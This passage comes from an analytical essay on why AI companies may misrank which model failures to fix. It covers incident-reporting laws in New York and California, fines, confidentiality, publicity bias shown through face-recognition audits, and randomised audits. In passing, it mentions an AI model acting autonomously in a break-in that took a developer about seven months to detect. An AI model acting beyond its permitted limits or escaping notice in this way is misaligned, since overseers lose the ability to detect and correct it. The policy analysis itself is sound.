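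New York's shorter deadline makes no difference to a failure that doesn't meet the definition. Lawmakers in both states had considered broader definitions. In California, amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to a State Assembly analysis. An earlier New York bill, published by the State Senate, covered a model acting autonomously if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The break-in might have met that test.

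New York Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed allowing 15 days to report an incident and requiring a report only once one had definitely occurred. In negotiations, legislators won the stricter 72-hour rule and "reasonable belief" test, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

These reporting duties penalise developers for not reporting a failure, but don't set a date for repairing it. The penalty depends little on how many people the failure hurt. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, explains that only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, so victims can't use it to sue.

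Confidentiality also limits the pressure. California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous totals once a year, starting in 2027. EU companies report to the authorities, not the public. Confidentiality makes sense because a public report could help attackers and companies may be more candid in private. But investors and customers can't react to reports they never see, and their reaction may be what made the mines safer.

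### How publicity can distort the ranking

Publicity raises the business cost of the failures that attract attention, which may not be the ones that hurt people most. It could make triage worse if a company moves staff from a serious failure that gets little attention to a trivial one in the news.

The celebrity test provides some evidence for this. The companies had nearly eliminated the gap on gender, which the audits had measured. But when the same products estimated people's ages, the best and worst groups differed by 29.5 points at Microsoft and 29.1 at Amazon. Clarifai's gap on age was only 11.2 points, though it got nearly half of all ages wrong. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors have tested in public. The figures show that the improvement didn't spread to age, but nobody had measured the age gaps earlier, so we can't tell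 whether the audits made them worse.

More accurate gender classification may not have been the most valuable repair either. Raji and colleagues point out that the task can harm transgender people even when the software works as intended. Companies were also offering face analysis to police and immigration authorities, where a mistake could deprive someone of their freedom. IBM left the face recognition market in June 2020, and Microsoft and Amazon stopped selling the technology to police, at least for a time. These decisions followed large protests against racism in policing, so publicity can also draw attention to a bigger harm.

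A rushed repair can move the harm to someone else. IBM built a more varied collection of faces from photographs on the website Flickr to address weaknesses like those in the audit. This made the product more accurate for the people it analyzed, but it took some privacy from the people in the photographs, who hadn't agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

The four invented failures from the earlier model show when publicity is likely to help. The company can fix two of them. The figures are the company's expected losses in millions of dollars.

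| Outside pressure | Image error | Leaked reasoning | Delusions | Voice fraud | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | **20** | **5** | 2 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Fine of 20% of the harm | **20.01** | 5 | 6 | **6.3** | 30.05 |
| The same fine, and news stories about the leak | **20.01** | **8** | 6 | 6.3 | 0.05 |
| Fine of 100% of the harm | 20.05 | 5 | **22** | **30.3** | 50 |
| The same fine, and the same news stories | 20.05 | 8 | **22** | **30.3** | 50 |

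(Bold marks the two failures the company fixes.)

With the smaller fine, $3 million of bad publicity about the leak pushes the fraud out of the queue and leaves $30 million of harm unprevented, but the same publicity changes nothing if the fine is larger. Publicity is therefore most likely to distort the ranking when harm costs the company little. It can also improve the ranking if it is about the more harmful failure. News stories that added $5 million to what the fraud costs the company would move it above the leak even without a fine.

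### Deadlines, fines and audits

A deadline is less prone to this distortion than a press campaign because it can apply to every reported failure. The CERT Coordination Center, for example, normally publishes a software flaw 45 days after telling the vendor, whether or not journalists are interested. Publication will still hurt the company more if the failure is embarrassing, so a fixed penalty for missing the deadline would treat failures more equally.

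One deadline can't suit every model failure, because some remedies take much longer than others. A regulator could set a short deadline for reducing the harm and a longer one for the full repair. The starting point also matters. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts at discovery, which gives a company some reason not to look for failures. Anthropic's staff took about seven months to find one of its break-ins, and a deadline like California's wouldn't have made them find it sooner.

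Fines tied to harm address the problem most directly, because they raise pass-through. They also have to exceed what the company earns from the failure, as Meta's comparison of expected fines with its scam-ad revenue illustrates. Taiwan's fine for each scam ad came close to this design, and the ads moved to other countries. The main difficulty is measuring the harm. If regulators learn about it from the news, they will fine companies for newsworthy failures and the distortion will return.

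Audits can find harms that the news misses, but only if companies can't predict what auditors will test. Suppose there are 20 kinds of harm and a company neglects five of them. If the auditor always tests the same four, the company can make sure it neglects only harms that won't be tested. If the auditor picks four at random each year, the chance of testing at least one neglected harm is about 72 per cent in one audit and about 98 per cent over three.

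American mine inspectors do something similar by returning regularly, at least twice a year for surface mines and four times a year for underground ones. They also check many aspects of safety, whereas the face audits tested a single task. That may be why injuries fell along with citations.

Raji and colleagues recommend that auditors also examine how a company builds and tests its products. They cite studies in Australia and Malaysia in which companies paid more of their tax after auditors checked their internal procedures as well as their accounts. For an AI company, such an audit could include a random sample of closed and postponed tickets. Auditors could then score the harm themselves and compare repair times for failures that hurt customers and failures that hurt other people.
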